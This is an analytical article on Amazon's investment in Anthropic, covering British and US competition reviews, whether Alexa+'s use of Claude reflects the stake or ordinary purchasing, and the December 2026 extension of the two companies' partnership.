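In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Amazon's first $4 billion investment in Anthropic did not qualify for a merger investigation. Anthropic's turnover in Britain was below the £70 million threshold, and the companies' combined share of any British market was too small.

The authority based that decision on size, so it is little evidence of whether Amazon could influence Anthropic. Two months later, the authority reviewed Google's investment in Anthropic and concluded that Google had not acquired enough influence for the deal to count as a merger. Anthropic has since grown so much that its British turnover would probably exceed the limit, even though Parliament has raised it to £100 million. Amazon's lack of votes would still count against treating its stake as a takeover.

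In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Amazon, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships. Its staff reported a year later that cloud companies had obtained rights such as equity, a share of revenue and a say in some decisions, and that AI developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. The staff warned that such deals could make it costly for developers to change suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers.

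The staff were studying the market and did not conclude that the Amazon–Anthropic deal broke the law. Their concern about changing suppliers looks less serious now that Anthropic buys so much from Google and SpaceX. Their concern about sensitive information is harder to dismiss, because Amazon builds Nova and Ergo while working closely with Anthropic on the chips that Claude runs on.

### What Claude's place in Alexa+ can show

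Amazon's investment in Anthropic may have less to do with Alexa+'s use of Claude than many people would assume. Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, more than it has offered Anthropic, but has not said that Alexa+ uses any OpenAI model. Lyft and Pfizer use Claude through Bedrock, though neither is known as an investor in Anthropic.

Amazon's investment in OpenAI is an imperfect comparison because it dates from February 2026, when Alexa+ was already finished. Amazon began investing in Anthropic while it was still rebuilding Alexa. That early investment probably made Claude easier to adopt, because it reportedly came with a free allowance of Claude and the two companies' engineers were already working together.

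Using Claude in Alexa+ costs Amazon money, so it is not itself a return on the investment. Suppose Amazon pays Anthropic $1 and half of it is profit. Amazon's 14.7% share of that profit is about 7 cents. Anthropic may also spend some of the other 50 cents at AWS, but Amazon then has to pay to run the computers. The stake therefore works like a small discount, and would rarely justify choosing Claude over a model that did the job as well for 20% less.

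The stock market could in theory give Amazon a stronger incentive to spend on Claude. After its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about 50 times its annualized first-half revenue. If investors valued Amazon's payments like any other revenue, each extra $1 a year that Amazon spent on Claude would add about $50 to Anthropic's value and about $7 to Amazon's stake. Investors would probably see through this if Amazon tried it on a large scale. The internal documents about Alexa+ also show managers planning instead to move work off Claude to save money.

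That plan is also evidence that Amazon did not depend completely on Claude. Amazon wanted to keep Claude for complex reasoning, so it probably did depend on Claude for some difficult requests in early 2026. But companies commonly depend on a supplier for part of one product. Anthropic's dependence on Amazon is similarly limited. It needs a great deal of computing from AWS, but it can buy more elsewhere, and the $131 billion it held before the listing would have covered the entire AWS minimum.

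Ordinary purchasing explains most of what is known about Alexa+. Amazon uses Claude where it performs well enough to justify the price, and looks for substitutes where it doesn't. But most customers don't get the free allowance or the reported right to distil Claude, which may be benefits of the wider partnership.

Amazon and Anthropic extended that partnership again on 2 December 2026. Businesses and governments that must keep data in their own buildings can now run Claude there, on equipment that AWS installs and manages. Amazon named the Turkish bank Akbank and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras among the organisations looking to do this. The companies also introduced a preview of Claude Managed Agents, a service for building agents on Bedrock.

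The extension is good evidence that both companies still want to sell Claude together, ten months after Amazon agreed to invest in OpenAI, but it is poor evidence about Alexa+ because a bank in Istanbul and a home voice assistant have very different needs. Amazon was not favouring Claude that week. On 1 December it had released Ergo, and OpenAI had announced an expanded agreement with AWS that included customer credits and a preview of managed agents running on OpenAI's models.
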